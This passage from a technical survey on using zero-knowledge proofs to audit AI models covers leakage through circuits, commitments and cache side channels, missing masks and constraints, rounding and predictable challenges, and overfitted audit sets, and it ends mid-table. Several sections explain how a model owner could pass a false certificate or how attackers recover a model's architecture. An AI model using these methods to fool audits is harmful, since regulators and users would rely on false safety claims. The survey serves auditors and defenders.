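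Coarse thresholds limit what a verifier can learn, even by asking many questions. If the owner proves error rates only in steps of five percentage points, there are 20 possible bands, so the verifier can learn at most about 4.3 bits. But a regulator can't tell an error rate of 1% from one of 4.9%, or notice that a model is slowly getting worse. Uddin and colleagues expect that examiners may want the actual figures for this reason.

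The parties can also limit the number of questions. This is easy in an audit, where the owner knows who is asking, as long as the verifiers don't pool their answers. Ten regulators who each ask about one threshold can together learn as much as one regulator who asks about ten, and if the proofs are publicly verifiable, anyone can combine the answers.

Limits are much harder to enforce on a public service. To protect the width of a model's last layer, Carlini and colleagues considered capping certain queries for each prompt. The cap must not depend on the width, or it would reveal the width. The provider must also record every customer's queries and compare them across accounts, which threatens privacy. Detection is difficult because, as *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) notes, each query can look innocent on its own, and the suspicious pattern may appear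 only over many requests.

Anthropic's restrictions also burden legitimate customers. New accounts on several models can no longer edit the conversation around a block of reasoning, and on the newest models no account can. Anthropic acknowledges such edits have legitimate uses. 许 reports that some developers have had to change their software, and that Anthropic charges for blocked requests even when the block was a mistake, although it puts the rate of mistakes below 0.1%. Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paid requests.

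Where a regulator needs actual figures, the owner can add random noise to them. Differential privacy is the standard way to decide how much. It usually protects individual people in a dataset, but the same definition can protect a model's result on an individual test case. A random procedure A for publishing results satisfies it with parameter ε if, for every set V of possible published results and any two models θ and θ′ whose results differ on only one test case,

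$$\Pr[A(\theta)\in V]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(\theta')\in V]$$

Suppose a verifier learns that a model makes 37 errors on a list, and 38 after the auditor adds one more case. Without noise, the verifier then knows that the model got the new case wrong. With ε = 0.5, the usual kind of noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 errors, so a difference of one is weak evidence that the model got the new case wrong. The protection weakens with every answer because the values of ε add up. A verifier who could repeat one question indefinitely would average out the noise, so the parties also need to limit the total ε.

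Noise also lets a dishonest owner manipulate the published figures and blame the randomness, as Biswas and Cormode (2022) point out in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*. Nobody can check, because revealing the noise would defeat its purpose. Their solution combines private and public randomness. In a simple version, the owner commits to 100 secret random bits, and then the verifier publishes 100 random bits of its own. The owner counts the positions where the two lists differ, subtracts 50, and adds the result to the true number of errors. It then proves in zero knowledge that it did this correctly. Because the owner committed to its bits first, it couldn't choose the noise. The verifier never sees those bits, so it can't subtract the noise. The owner does know the noise before it publishes, however, so the verifier must treat an abandoned run as a failure. Otherwise the owner could keep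 restarting until the noise was in its favour.

Researchers have built several systems like this. Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling*, prove that a noisy answer about someone's age comes from a digitally signed identity card. Repetto, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *PAC to the Future*, use a related definition of privacy that often needs less noise, and prove that a server calculated and added the noise correctly. They tested simple clustering and classification methods on small datasets and consider the approach feasible for small to medium applications. In their implementation, the verifier supplies the random numbers and the server keeps the scale of the noise secret. A model owner would have to change this, because a verifier that got two answers to the same question could use the random numbers it supplied to work out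 the scale and remove the noise.

Noise can also cause acceptable models to fail when an auditor uses the noisy figure to decide whether a model passes. Suppose an auditor wants to certify models with at most 50 errors in 1,000 cases and divides a total budget of ε = 1 equally among ten questions. The noise on each answer then has a standard deviation of 14 errors. To keep the chance of certifying a model with more than 50 errors below 1%, the auditor must require a noisy count of 11 or less. A model with only 20 errors would fail four times in five. If the auditor asked one question and used the whole budget on it, a limit of 47 would be enough.

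## What can leak through the circuit, the commitment or the machine that makes the proof?

Fixed questions, coarse thresholds and noise limit what the proved statements reveal. But the owner also has to turn the model into a circuit, publish a commitment and run proving software, and each of these steps can reveal more than the specification does. Every verifier, even a remote one, gets the commitment, the proof and the circuit's public description. But to watch the memory of the computer that makes the proof, someone normally needs to run a program on that computer.

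### The circuit

The owner translates the model's computation into a list of arithmetic constraints, called a circuit. For the small network with six weights, the constraints would require that z₁ equals one hidden number times x₁ plus another times x₂, that z₁ then goes through ReLU, and so on. The pattern of constraints reveals the model's architecture even though the numbers are secret, and the verifier normally needs that pattern to check the proof. In March 2025, Balan and colleagues called this a notable limitation of zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning.

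A proof can reveal a model's design in detail. In a convolutional network, a type used mainly for images, each layer slides small grids of weights called kernels across the picture. *Architecture-private Zero-knowledge Proof of Neural Networks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists what earlier proofs for such networks reveal: the number and order of the layers, the size of the kernels, how far a kernel moves at each step, and the residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry one layer's output past the next few layers. A competitor couldn't run the model with this information, but could copy the design and train its own weights.

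Other uses of zero-knowledge proofs have the same problem. *Cheesecloth* (2023) describes a way to prove that a program has a security flaw without revealing how to exploit it. Its circuit reveals an upper limit on how long the program ran, and an earlier system, vRAM, showed the verifier every instruction. Neither leak breaks zero knowledge, because the circuit is part of the public statement and the simulator gets it too.

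An owner who tailors the circuit to one model can also reveal something about its weights. *TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) sets half of a model's weights to zero and deletes the constraints for multiplying by them, since those products add nothing to a sum. Together with smaller lookup tables, this cut the memory needed for proving by 67% and the time by 46% for a small image classifier, which lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, a smaller circuit also has a smaller verification key, the public data a verifier needs to check its proofs. Someone who knows the architecture can work out how large the full circuit would be and use the key's size to estimate what share of the weights is zero.

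Maheri and colleagues count the share of zero weights as known leakage. The simulator in their security proof receives this share, so the proof establishes secrecy only for everything else. They think the leak is highly unlikely to harm privacy, and its small size supports them, since the exact number of zeros among a million weights carries at most 20 bits of information. Knowing *which* weights are zero could reveal nearly a million bits, but according to Maheri and colleagues, the circuit mixes weights with other constants, which hides their positions.

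One proposal for hiding the share of zeros is to add dummy constraints, so that the size of the key gives only a noisy estimate of that share. Proving and verifying then take longer in proportion to the number of dummies. Hiding the share completely would require padding the circuit back to its full size, which would cancel the savings from deleting constraints.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses padding in a proof system for language models. Each feed-forward layer gets a circuit of the same fixed size, and smaller models leave some of it empty. Proving one such layer takes about 6.3 seconds whether the model is 64 or 768 numbers wide. Wang also says that the proofs stay about the same size and so don't reveal the architecture. But the verifier can still learn some of it. The provider sends a separate proof for each layer, so the verifier can count the layers. The attention circuits also grow with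 the model's width, and checking one takes 13 milliseconds at width 16 but 3.4 seconds at width 256.

### Proofs that hide the architecture

To keep the architecture secret, the owner has to commit to the pattern of constraints as well as the weights. This creates a new way to cheat, because a hidden circuit could leave the input unconnected to the output and so accept any answer. The owner must therefore also prove that the committed pattern describes a genuine network.

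Guo and colleagues do both for convolutional networks. They designed a form of constraint that makes it easier to commit to the architecture, and added a proof that the committed architecture is valid. On VGG16, a well-known image classifier, proving a batch of 64 runs took only 30% longer than with the best earlier scheme, which reveals the architecture.

*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) uses a "proof of proof". The owner first makes an ordinary proof that works through the network one matrix operation at a time. That proof would show the verifier how the operations connect, so the owner keeps it secret and publishes a second proof that the first is valid. For M operations on matrices n numbers wide, the size of the published proof grows with log(Mn). Doubling the number of layers adds only a small fixed amount, so the proof's size reveals little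 about the network.

A later design, from *Structured Matrix Constraint Systems for Architecture-Hiding Succinct Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Neural Networks* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2026), describes the architecture with tables that have roughly one entry per matrix instead of one per number. A hundred matrices of a thousand by a thousand need about a hundred entries instead of a hundred million. Cong, Chow and colleagues report faster proving than the 2025 scheme for deep networks, and say the method can scale to a billion parameters. FlashProve, which doesn't hide the architecture, has handled a model 400 times that size.

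Allen and colleagues see a fundamental tension between efficiency and privacy, because an owner who hides the architecture gives up shortcuts designed for it. The 30% overhead that Guo and colleagues report suggests that the loss of efficiency can be modest for image classifiers. Many owners won't need to hide the architecture, since their models follow published designs and only the weights are valuable, but a laboratory with an unpublished design has more to protect.

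### The commitment

The simplest way to commit to a model in advance is to publish a hash of its weights. Nobody can work back from the hash to the weights, but anyone who already has a candidate model can hash it and see whether the hashes match. A customer might discover that a supposedly proprietary model is a free one under another name, and a person buying stolen weights could check that the file is genuine.

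The test works only for an exact copy, because changing a single weight gives a completely different hash. It also can't find an unknown model by trial and error, since even 100 weights of 4 bits each have 2⁴⁰⁰ possible combinations. But someone who knows almost everything about a model only has to search for the rest. If a company takes a public model and changes one secret 16-bit number in a known place, an outsider can find the new value with at most 65,536 hashes.

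A randomised commitment prevents this. The arithmetic modulo 23 from Schnorr's protocol is enough to show why. Suppose an owner commits to a hidden weight of 5 by publishing 2⁵, which is 9. Anyone can try the eleven possible weights and find the 5, and with large numbers a person could still test any particular guess. The owner can instead pick a random mask ρ, here 3, and publish

$$\mathsf{com}=2^{5}\cdot 13^{3}\equiv 9\cdot 12\equiv 16 \pmod{23}$$

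The value 16 also fits a weight of 1 with a mask of 2, because 2·13² leaves the same remainder. Each of the eleven possible weights fits 16 with exactly one mask, so the commitment reveals nothing about the weight, even to someone who guesses it correctly. The owner can't switch to another weight later unless it knows which power of 2 gives 13. That power is easy to find here but infeasible to find with numbers of realistic size.

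Several published systems use the weaker kind. South and colleagues publish a hash of the weights. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* suggests a hash "uniquely representing the model's parameters", which would let anyone with a candidate model test whether it matches. NanoZK uses a Merkle root, a hash built up from hashes of smaller pieces. It computes the root from a standard encoding of the weights, so everyone with the same weights gets the same root. It does add fresh random masks when it commits to the intermediate values of each run.

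Wang argues that extracting NanoZK's weights from its proofs is no easier than guessing weights until they match the public commitment. This strongly protects the weights from someone who knows nothing about the model, but someone who already has the right candidate can confirm it in one attempt. Wang's security proof doesn't rule this out, because the simulator receives the commitment as part of the public statement.

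TeleSparse has a less obvious version of the problem because it stores the weights in the part of the circuit that stays the same for every proof, and commitments to that part go into the verification key. Unless the software adds a random mask when it creates the key, anyone with a candidate model could generate that model's key and compare it with the real one.

*Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025) describes the polynomial commitments in many of these systems as binding but only "optionally" hiding, so an owner has to check that hiding is turned on. The owner must also keep the mask safe, because without it the owner can't prove anything about the committed model. If an auditor has a copy of the model and needs to compare it with the commitment, the owner can share the mask in confidence.

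### The machine

Even if a proof is perfectly designed, the program that generates it can leak information through side channels such as its timing or memory use. Tramer, Boneh and Paterson (2020), in *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, found two timing problems in Zcash and Monero, cryptocurrencies designed to keep payments private. In both, a remote attacker could identify the recipient of a payment by measuring how quickly computers on the network responded to certain requests. In Zcash, the time needed to generate a zero-knowledge proof also depended on the secret amount of the payment. The developers fixed the first problem. The second may be hard to measure and exploit remotely, according to Stanford University's summary of the work.

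A customer who requests a proof about an AI model can also time it, and proving times may differ greatly between models. In TeleSparse's tests on one machine, a proof for the image classifier took 564 seconds with the original model and 307 seconds with the reduced one. Network delays wouldn't hide a four-minute gap, so a customer who knew the architecture and the hardware could guess that the owner had removed many of the weights. The owner can prevent this by releasing every proof at the same fixed time after the request.

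To get more detailed leaks, an attacker must run a program on the prover's own processor. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which several programs may share. The attacker can detect from delays in their own program when other programs have displaced its data, and so learn something about what those programs are doing.

*Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger, 2024) examines low-level software that many proof systems rely on and reports potential leaks in several widely used libraries for arithmetic with remainders. To add 9 and 8 modulo 23, a program can stop at 17, but to add 19 and 8 it has to subtract 23 from 27. If it runs the subtraction only when necessary, an observer who detects the extra step learns something about the secret numbers. A hash function built on such a library has the same weakness.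 Some hash functions also look up secret values in tables, so the memory location they read depends on the secret.

These leaks could expose the witness. Mukherjee and colleagues studied proofs of membership, such as a proof that someone owns one of many digital coins, not proofs about neural networks. But a model owner that hashes its weights with the same software might expose their values in the same way. The remedy is constant-time code, which performs the same steps whatever the numbers are. Mukherjee and colleagues rewrote some of the libraries this way and found that it doesn't necessarily slow them down much.

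Constant-time arithmetic doesn't hide the architecture, because a larger layer still needs more arithmetic. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) showed how much an observer can learn from this. In its scenario, a company runs a proving service and keeps its model's architecture secret. The attacker runs a program on the same processor, with no special privileges and no access to the company's memory or files.

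The researchers tested two systems, TeleSparse and EZKL, a popular open-source toolkit that converts models into circuits. Both use a proof system called Halo2. For each proof, the software works through the model twice, once to work out the circuit's size and once to fill it in. For a layer that applies 64 kernels of 3 × 3 × 3 weights to a 224 × 224-pixel colour image, EZKL multiplies 27 weights by the 27 matching image values more than 3.2 million times, in 64 rounds, one for each kernel. A larger kernel makes each of these steps longer, while more kernels add rounds, and both leave traces in the cache.

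Deng and colleagues ran 30 trials for each combination of software and model and observed a single proof in each trial. In the table, "layer settings" are details such as kernel size and number of channels. "Exact structure" is the share of trials in which the researchers recovered every operation in the right order with all its connections.

| Software and model | Types of operation | Layer settings | Exact structure |
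|---|---|---|---|
| EZKL, VGG16 | 99.4% | 95.6% | 93.3% |
| EZKL, ResNet-18 | 98.8% | 94.1% | 86.7% |
| TeleSparse, VGG16 | 98.5% | 92.7% | 90.0% |
| TeleSparse, ResNet-18 | 97.7% | 90.4% | 80.0% |

On average, the attack identified 98.6% of the operations and 93.2% of the layer settings. ResNet-18 was harder because it has residual connections, but the attack still recovered its exact structure in 50 of 60 trials. It didn't recover any weights or inputs, because the loops have the same length whatever numbers they process.

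The conditions favoured the attacker. Deng and colleagues had already measured many individual layers on the same hardware and software, and between 92% and 97% of the layers in the target models had settings they had seen before. They used one desktop processor and two well-known image classifiers, and didn't test provers that run on GPUs, as FlashProve does. A new kind of language model on a busy cloud server would probably be a harder target.

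The attack also matters only if the architecture is secret. Maheri and colleagues assume it is public, so the attack on TeleSparse reveals nothing they promised to hide. The finding is more worrying for schemes that hide the architecture, though Deng and colleagues didn't test those. A proof that hides the architecture from the verifier is less useful if another customer of the same cloud service can work it out from the cache.

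Their defence groups similar layers and pads each one to the largest dimensions in its group, within limits the developer sets on the extra work. Padding every layer to the size of the largest in the model would take a lot of computation. A layer with 64 channels in and 64 out would do 64 times as much work if padded to 512 of each. For VGG16 on TeleSparse, group padding cut the share of layer settings recovered from 92.7% to 24.6% and increased the total load by 53%. The defence doesn't hide the types of operation, because every layer would then have to do the work of every possible operation.

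An owner can prevent most leaks through the processor's cache by generating proofs on machines it doesn't share with anyone. A verifier who only receives proofs over the internet can't observe the cache, but an auditor who installs monitoring software on the owner's server might be able to.

### When the masks are missing

A programming error can leak secrets through the proof itself, where any remote verifier can look for them. Proof systems protect the witness by adding random masks that don't affect the verifier's check. For example, the polynomial for the small network's output weights, 1 − 1.5r, is masked by adding c·r(r − 1), where c is random. If a programmer forgets the mask, the verifier sees −2 at r = 2 instead of −2 + 2c, and learns an equation about the real weights. The proof passes with or without the mask, so a verifier's acceptance is no evidence that the proof kept anything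 secret. PANDA's published test code, which leaves out the masks, also produces proofs that pass.

The software library gnark had a flaw of this kind until 2024. Leip, in *Two Vulnerabilities in gnark's Groth16 Proofs*, explains it with a prover who knows two secret factors of 30. There are six possibilities if the order matters and neither factor is 1, and the proof shouldn't reveal whether the prover used 3 and 10 or, say, 5 and 6. But some of gnark's proofs included a commitment to the secret numbers without a mask. GitLab's *CVE-2024-45040* (2024) gives the formula as

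$$c=\sum_i w_i b_i$$

where the w_i are the secret values and the b_i come from the proving key. It describes the commitment as binding but "not hiding". An attacker could calculate c for each of the six pairs and see which one matched.

NIST's *CVE-2024-45040 Detail* confirms that the flaw didn't affect completeness or soundness, and notes that guessing the committed values becomes infeasible when there are many of them. A commitment to a whole layer of weights would therefore normally be safe from a blind search, but four 4-bit weights have only 65,536 possible combinations.

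Even a large commitment of this form could reveal a small update. Suppose an owner commits to a million 8-bit weights, changes one of them and commits again with the same b_i. If the attacker subtracts one commitment from the other, the unchanged weights cancel out. That leaves about 510 million combinations of position and change, few enough for an ordinary computer to try them all. Version 0.11.0 of gnark fixed the flaw by adding a random value to each commitment.

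The design that programmers follow can also contain mistakes. PLONK is a widely used proof system, and Halo2 uses an extended version of its circuit format. Sefranek's *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK* reports that PLONK's designers had argued only informally that it was zero-knowledge, and that the original specification had a vulnerability. The designers corrected the specification in 2022. Sefranek then constructed a simulator for the new version and proved that this version is statistically zero-knowledge. The company Dusk made a different mistake. Zokyo's *Dusk Network* explains that Dusk's original PLONK software left out some of the masks.

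An owner can catch the crudest errors by generating two proofs from the same inputs and comparing them part by part. Comparing only the complete proofs would have missed the gnark flaw, because the faulty commitment stayed the same while other parts of each proof contained fresh random numbers. Even if every part differs, the proof may have too few masks, so the owner also needs a security proof for the design and an expert review of the code.

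The owner should do this before publishing anything. An attacker can observe the cache only while the proof is being made, but anyone can save a published proof and examine it years later. The gnark update protects new proofs but not those already published.

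## When can an accepted proof be wrong about the specification?

A missing mask harms only the owner. The risk to the verifier is that its software might accept a proof even though the hidden model doesn't meet the specification. Strictly speaking, acceptance shows only that a program returned "yes". To conclude anything about the model, the verifier has to trust four things, any of which can fail while the others hold: that integer arithmetic gives the same result as the model's own arithmetic, that the circuit rules out every wrong calculation, that nobody can fool the proof system in practice, and that the software follows the design.

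### Rounding

The owner turns the model's numbers into integers by multiplying each one by a scaling factor and rounding. For example, suppose a model computes the score y = 3a − b with hidden weights a = 0.26 and b = 0.77, and the specification is y ≤ 0. The true score is 0.78 − 0.77 = 0.01, so the model fails. If the owner rounds the weights down to tenths, they become 0.2 and 0.7, the score becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, and the model passes. The owner may have followed every rule, and the proof is correct about the rounded model. Rounding to hundredths would leave the weights unchanged, and the model would fail.

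PANDA, the system that certifies robustness across a region of inputs, normally uses 14 bits per number, which allows 16,384 values. Zhong and colleagues measured how much its final limits differ from those CROWN computes in ordinary arithmetic.

| Model | Bits | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander controller, ReLU | 14 | −0.09% |
| Digits, 4 × 1,024, ReLU | 14 | −0.01% |
| Digits, 4 × 1,024, sigmoid | 14 | 2.48% |
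| Digits, 4 × 1,024, tanh | 14 | 6.33% |
| FairProof's model, 10 hidden neurons | 8 | −12.60% |

Errors build up from layer to layer. With tanh, the drift was 1.83% for three layers of 1,024 neurons and 6.33% for four. Zhong and colleagues say the drift is limited to single-digit percentages, but the last row is an exception. That row comes from a single test at 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. They expect higher precision to reduce drift.

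Zhong and colleagues ran PANDA only on claims that CROWN had certified, and it proved all of them. These tests show that rounding didn't make an honest owner lose any certificates, but they couldn't have detected a false claim that passed because of rounding. A more informative test would be to run PANDA on claims that CROWN couldn't certify, such as the other 97 in the benchmark for telling robots' text from humans', and examine any that passed.

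Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this gap. PANDA proves that the rounded numbers satisfy the rounded constraints. Even the conclusion that the *rounded* network is robust needs a further assumption, which they have not established. This is because PANDA also rounds the limits and the enclosing lines, so an upper limit that is rounded down may no longer be an upper limit, and because its tables contain the activation function at only finitely many points.

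Azkaban, the rival system that uses zonotopes, avoids this problem by applying interval arithmetic to the rounding. In the example, a lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and b between 0.7 and 0.8, so y lies between 3·0.2 − 0.8 = −0.2 and 3·0.3 − 0.7 = 0.2. The upper end is above 0, so the owner can't prove the false claim. However, an owner whose true score was −0.01 would probably fail too, even though the claim would be true. Zhong and colleagues suggest adapting Azkaban's analysis to PANDA, which would give an auditor much better grounds for trust than a drift measurement.

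### Proving floating-point arithmetic

Even if a proof treats rounding rigorously, the computation it covers can differ from the one the provider runs if the provider serves the model in different arithmetic. GPUs use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of additions can change the result. With two significant digits, 1.0 + 0.04 rounds back to 1.0, and adding another 0.04 still gives 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.08, and the total of 1.08 rounds to 1.1.

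In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving the GPU's actual floating-point calculations. They would use a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which is a proof system that can run ordinary programs, with added components for the two number formats common in training. The virtual machine would check a random sample of the calculations. The GPU would have to perform its operations in a fixed order, which they say slows training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6 to 8.2%.

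This is a design for training runs, and its designers estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. They consider the integer approximation acceptable for proofs of inference. That seems right for a model that makes 20 errors when the limit is 50, but less so for a robustness limit just below zero.

Riasi, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed a system called ZIP to reduce the precision lost in proofs of inference. According to noze, the company Attestable describes the integer rounding in its prover's matrix multiplications as a temporary limitation.

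### Missing constraints

A circuit must contain enough constraints to rule out every wrong calculation. PANDA's rule for rounding shows what happens when one is missing. To convert the weight 0.26 from hundredths to tenths, the owner has to turn 26 into 2. The owner proves that hidden numbers q and r satisfy

$$10\cdot 26 = 100\,q + r,\qquad 0\le r<100$$

The only solution is q = 2 with remainder r = 60. Suppose a programmer forgets the condition on r. Then q = −50 and r = 5,260 also satisfy the equation, and the owner can use −5.0 as the rounded weight. The score becomes 3·(−5.0) − 0.7 = −15.7, and the model passes easily. Ordinary rounding changes a weight by less than a tenth, but a missing constraint lets the owner change it by almost any amount. The proof system has worked correctly, because the hidden numbers satisfy every constraint in the circuit.

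Ordinary testing won't reveal the mistake. An honest owner's software always computes q = 2, so its proofs pass with or without the condition. To find the mistake, someone has to look for wrong values that the circuit accepts.

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* that attackers have forged transactions by exploiting missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems. Developers of machine-learning circuits still have a reason to remove constraints, since each one adds to the proving time. Many are unnecessary, because the software that builds a circuit gives each operation every check it might need if used alone. If a ReLU step proves that a number is between 0 and 1,000 and the next layer proves that the same number is between 0 and 500, the ReLU step's range check adds nothing.

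But removing unnecessary checks one by one can be dangerous. Suppose a circuit requires

$$x+y=10,\qquad 0\le x\le 10,\qquad 0\le y\le 10$$

The range checks on x and y are each redundant, because either one follows from the equation and the other check. But a developer who removes both leaves only the equation, which x = 1,000 and y = −990 satisfy.

Xue and colleagues built a tool that avoids this problem. It works out facts about each hidden number, such as its possible range, and records which constraints each fact depends on. It removes a check only if the remaining constraints still imply everything the check enforced, without circular reasoning. On circuits from two widely used toolkits, with up to 25.3 million constraints, it removed an average of 25.5% of constraints (48.7% at most) and cut proving time by an average of 33.4% (72.8% at most). Earlier optimisers removed at most 0.4%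 of constraints because they analysed the constraints' form and not what they implied together.

The guarantee is that the smaller circuit accepts no hidden values that the original would have rejected. But if the original lacked a necessary constraint, the smaller one lacks it too.

An owner might also omit part of the proof. A PANDA proof consists of many smaller proofs about individual steps, so PANDA's verifier first uses the public architecture to determine which ones it should receive. It rejects the whole proof if any is missing, duplicated or out of place.

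### Predictable challenges

Even with a complete circuit, a proof system is sound only if the owner can't predict the verifier's random choices. In the small network from the discussion of PANDA, the true formula (0.5, −1.5) became a line with the value −5.5 at the random point r = 3. Suppose the owner knew in advance that the verifier would pick 3. It could commit to the false formula (0.35, −1.6), whose line has the same value there:

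$$0.35+3\,(-1.6-0.35)=-5.5$$

The check would pass, and the owner could claim a limit of −0.255 instead of the true −0.05.

In a one-message proof, the hash that supplies the challenge must cover the commitment and everything else the owner has fixed so far. If the software left out the commitment, the owner could compute r first and then choose a false formula to fit. The owner can also make many attempts in private. A one-in-a-billion chance of success is small in a live exchange, but a computer making a million attempts a second would succeed in about 17 minutes on average. One-message proofs therefore need a much smaller chance of error per attempt.

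Published work has shown that some non-interactive constructions can accept false statements. Security proofs in the random oracle model can't rule out attacks that exploit how a particular hash function works.

### FlashProve's machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. FlashProve uses one called Lean to prove that its protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge.

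They also released two verifiers, a C++ one for everyday use and a slow one in Lean with a proof that it accepts only statements the soundness theorem covers. Pogorelec reports that the two agreed on every test proof. That is reassuring, but an attacker would look for a proof, unlike those tested, that only the C++ verifier accepts. A regulator making an important decision could run the Lean verifier as well.

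According to Pogorelec, the developers warn that the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code might not match. To check, someone has to read the Lean statements by hand, and the release includes an interactive tool to help. The prover, the program that generates the proofs, has not been formally verified. This is mainly a risk for the model's owner. A faulty prover can't make a correct verifier accept a false statement, but it could leave out a mask and leak information about the weights, despite the zero-knowledge theorem.

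In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Anthropic's model to formalise the main theorems behind VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to certain proof systems. The formalisation gave strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but Dalal doesn't consider it a substitute for thorough peer review. If the formal definition of soundness leaves out something an auditor cares about, the proof checker, Lean, will still accept the proof.

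Lean itself can have bugs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two reports from August 2026 on soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, the component that checks proofs. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and a single command rechecks a development with all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote one of the new kernels, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, which the official kernel checked. A translation of con-leche into another programming language guards against bugs in Lean's compiler. Anyone who relies on FlashProve's theorems can therefore recheck them with several kernels, which are unlikely to share a bug.

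The larger gap, between the protocol in Lean and the running code, is harder to close, but recent work on the messaging app Signal suggests it can be closed. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's unmodified software, down to the instructions the processor runs. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. A similar proof for FlashProve's C++ verifier would remove the need to rely on test cases.

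### What to ask for before relying on an acceptance

Some published schemes don't define exactly what acceptance guarantees, so a verifier should ask for that definition. zkCNN, a scheme for image-recognition networks, can prove individual predictions and accuracy on a test set. Luck and colleagues found that it defines security for the predictions but not for the accuracy proof, so it isn't fully clear what a successful accuracy audit would guarantee.

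The verifier also needs to know the number format and a proven limit on the total rounding error, so that it can tighten the specification by that limit. In the example y = 3a − b, rounding a down to tenths lowers the score by less than 0.3, and rounding b down can only raise it. If the verifier requires a rounded score of −0.3 or less, the true score must be below 0. The model with a rounded score of −0.1 would fail this stricter requirement.

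If the architecture is public, the verifier should get the circuit's source code and generate the verification key itself, because a key from the owner might belong to a circuit that is missing a constraint. The verifier should also ask who has searched for wrong values that the circuit accepts, which proof system the owner uses, and which values go into the hash. It should run its own copy of the verifying software.

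Someone may still discover a flaw in the circuit after these checks. Xue and colleagues point out that attacks through missing constraints are hard to detect because the verifier sees only the proof. Zero knowledge makes this worse, since the verifier can't tell from an old proof whether the owner exploited the flaw. The verifier should require the owner to keep the committed parameters and the random bits used in the commitment, so that the owner can later make a new proof about the same model with a corrected circuit.

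## Does meeting the specification show that the model is safe?

If the verifier has made all these checks and the proof is flawless, the committed model meets the specification. How much this shows about the model's safety depends on what the specification covers. For a whole model, the specification is usually a score on a test set, which is a tiny sample of what users will ask.

### Known cases and fresh cases

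An auditor who tests an insurance company's model on 1,000 past claims wants to know how it will treat next year's claims, but the proof covers only the 1,000. Luck and colleagues express the difference as two conditions. The condition f(θ, S) = 1 means that the model passes on one particular audit set S, for example by making mistakes on at most 5% of it. The auditor would like to know something else:

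$$F(\theta)=1\iff \Pr_{S'\sim D}\big[f(\theta,S')=1\big]>p$$

Here D is the distribution that real claims come from, S′ is a fresh set drawn from it, and p is the required chance of passing. F means that the model would probably pass the same test on new claims. A zero-knowledge proof, however sound, establishes f only for the set named in its statement and doesn't establish F.

f is good evidence for F if the company hadn't seen S before committing, but may be worthless if it had. Luck and colleagues showed that a model can have a valid certificate of over 99% accuracy and still get fewer than 30% of fresh cases from the same distribution right. An extra proof that the owner followed the agreed training procedure doesn't rule this out, and the statistical tests they tried didn't reliably detect it.

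Owners often do see the test in advance, because auditors use public benchmarks or send their data to the company without first requiring it to finalise its model. Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six have no protection. The published descriptions of the other three, including zkCNN, lack the detail about timing needed to settle the matter, but they suggest using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The remaining three of the nine, including FairProof, resist the problem, but they guarantee only the cases they check, and Luck and colleagues haven't worked out what those guarantees imply about new cases. These findings don't mean that the cryptography in the nine schemes is broken.

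The remedy is to do things in a different order. The owner commits to the model, the auditor then draws n fresh cases and sends them over, and the owner proves the result on those. The owner can't have fitted the model to cases that the auditor had not yet chosen, so ordinary statistics apply. Let t be the error rate the auditor wants and δ a margin for sampling error. The auditor accepts if the measured error rate is at most t + δ. A model whose true error rate exceeds t + 2δ then passes with probability at most

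$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

and a model whose true rate is at most t fails with no more than the same probability.

With 40,000 cases, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true rate by more than one percentage point is at most about 0.0007. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most 5% and allows for this margin, a model passes with a measured rate of up to 6%, and the auditor can be confident that its true rate is no higher than 7%. With 10,000 cases, the same confidence requires a margin of two points, so a model passes with a measured rate of up to 7%, and the auditor can be confident only that its true rate is no higher than 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, and proving time typically grows with the number of cases.

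The bound applies to a single attempt. An owner who could submit 1,000 different bad models, each to a fresh test, might have nearly a 50% chance of having at least one pass. The auditor therefore has to count failed attempts as well as successes.

Fresh data is also expensive. The owner sees the cases during the audit, so the auditor can't safely reuse them for the owner's next model. Luck and colleagues suggest collecting new data regularly, auditing continuously on customers' requests, or using further cryptography to hide the cases during the audit. For a hospital, 40,000 new cases with reliable diagnoses could well cost more than the proof. Fresh data also doesn't help with claims about how the owner trained the model, such as a claim of differential privacy, because the owner chooses the training data.

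### How much a clean record rules out

For dangerous behaviour, an auditor may want to see no failures at all. Suppose the model passes all n fresh, independent cases. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

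So 3,000 clean cases leave room for one failure in 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million uses.

| Clean cases | Failure rate not ruled out | Failures in a million uses | Proving time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
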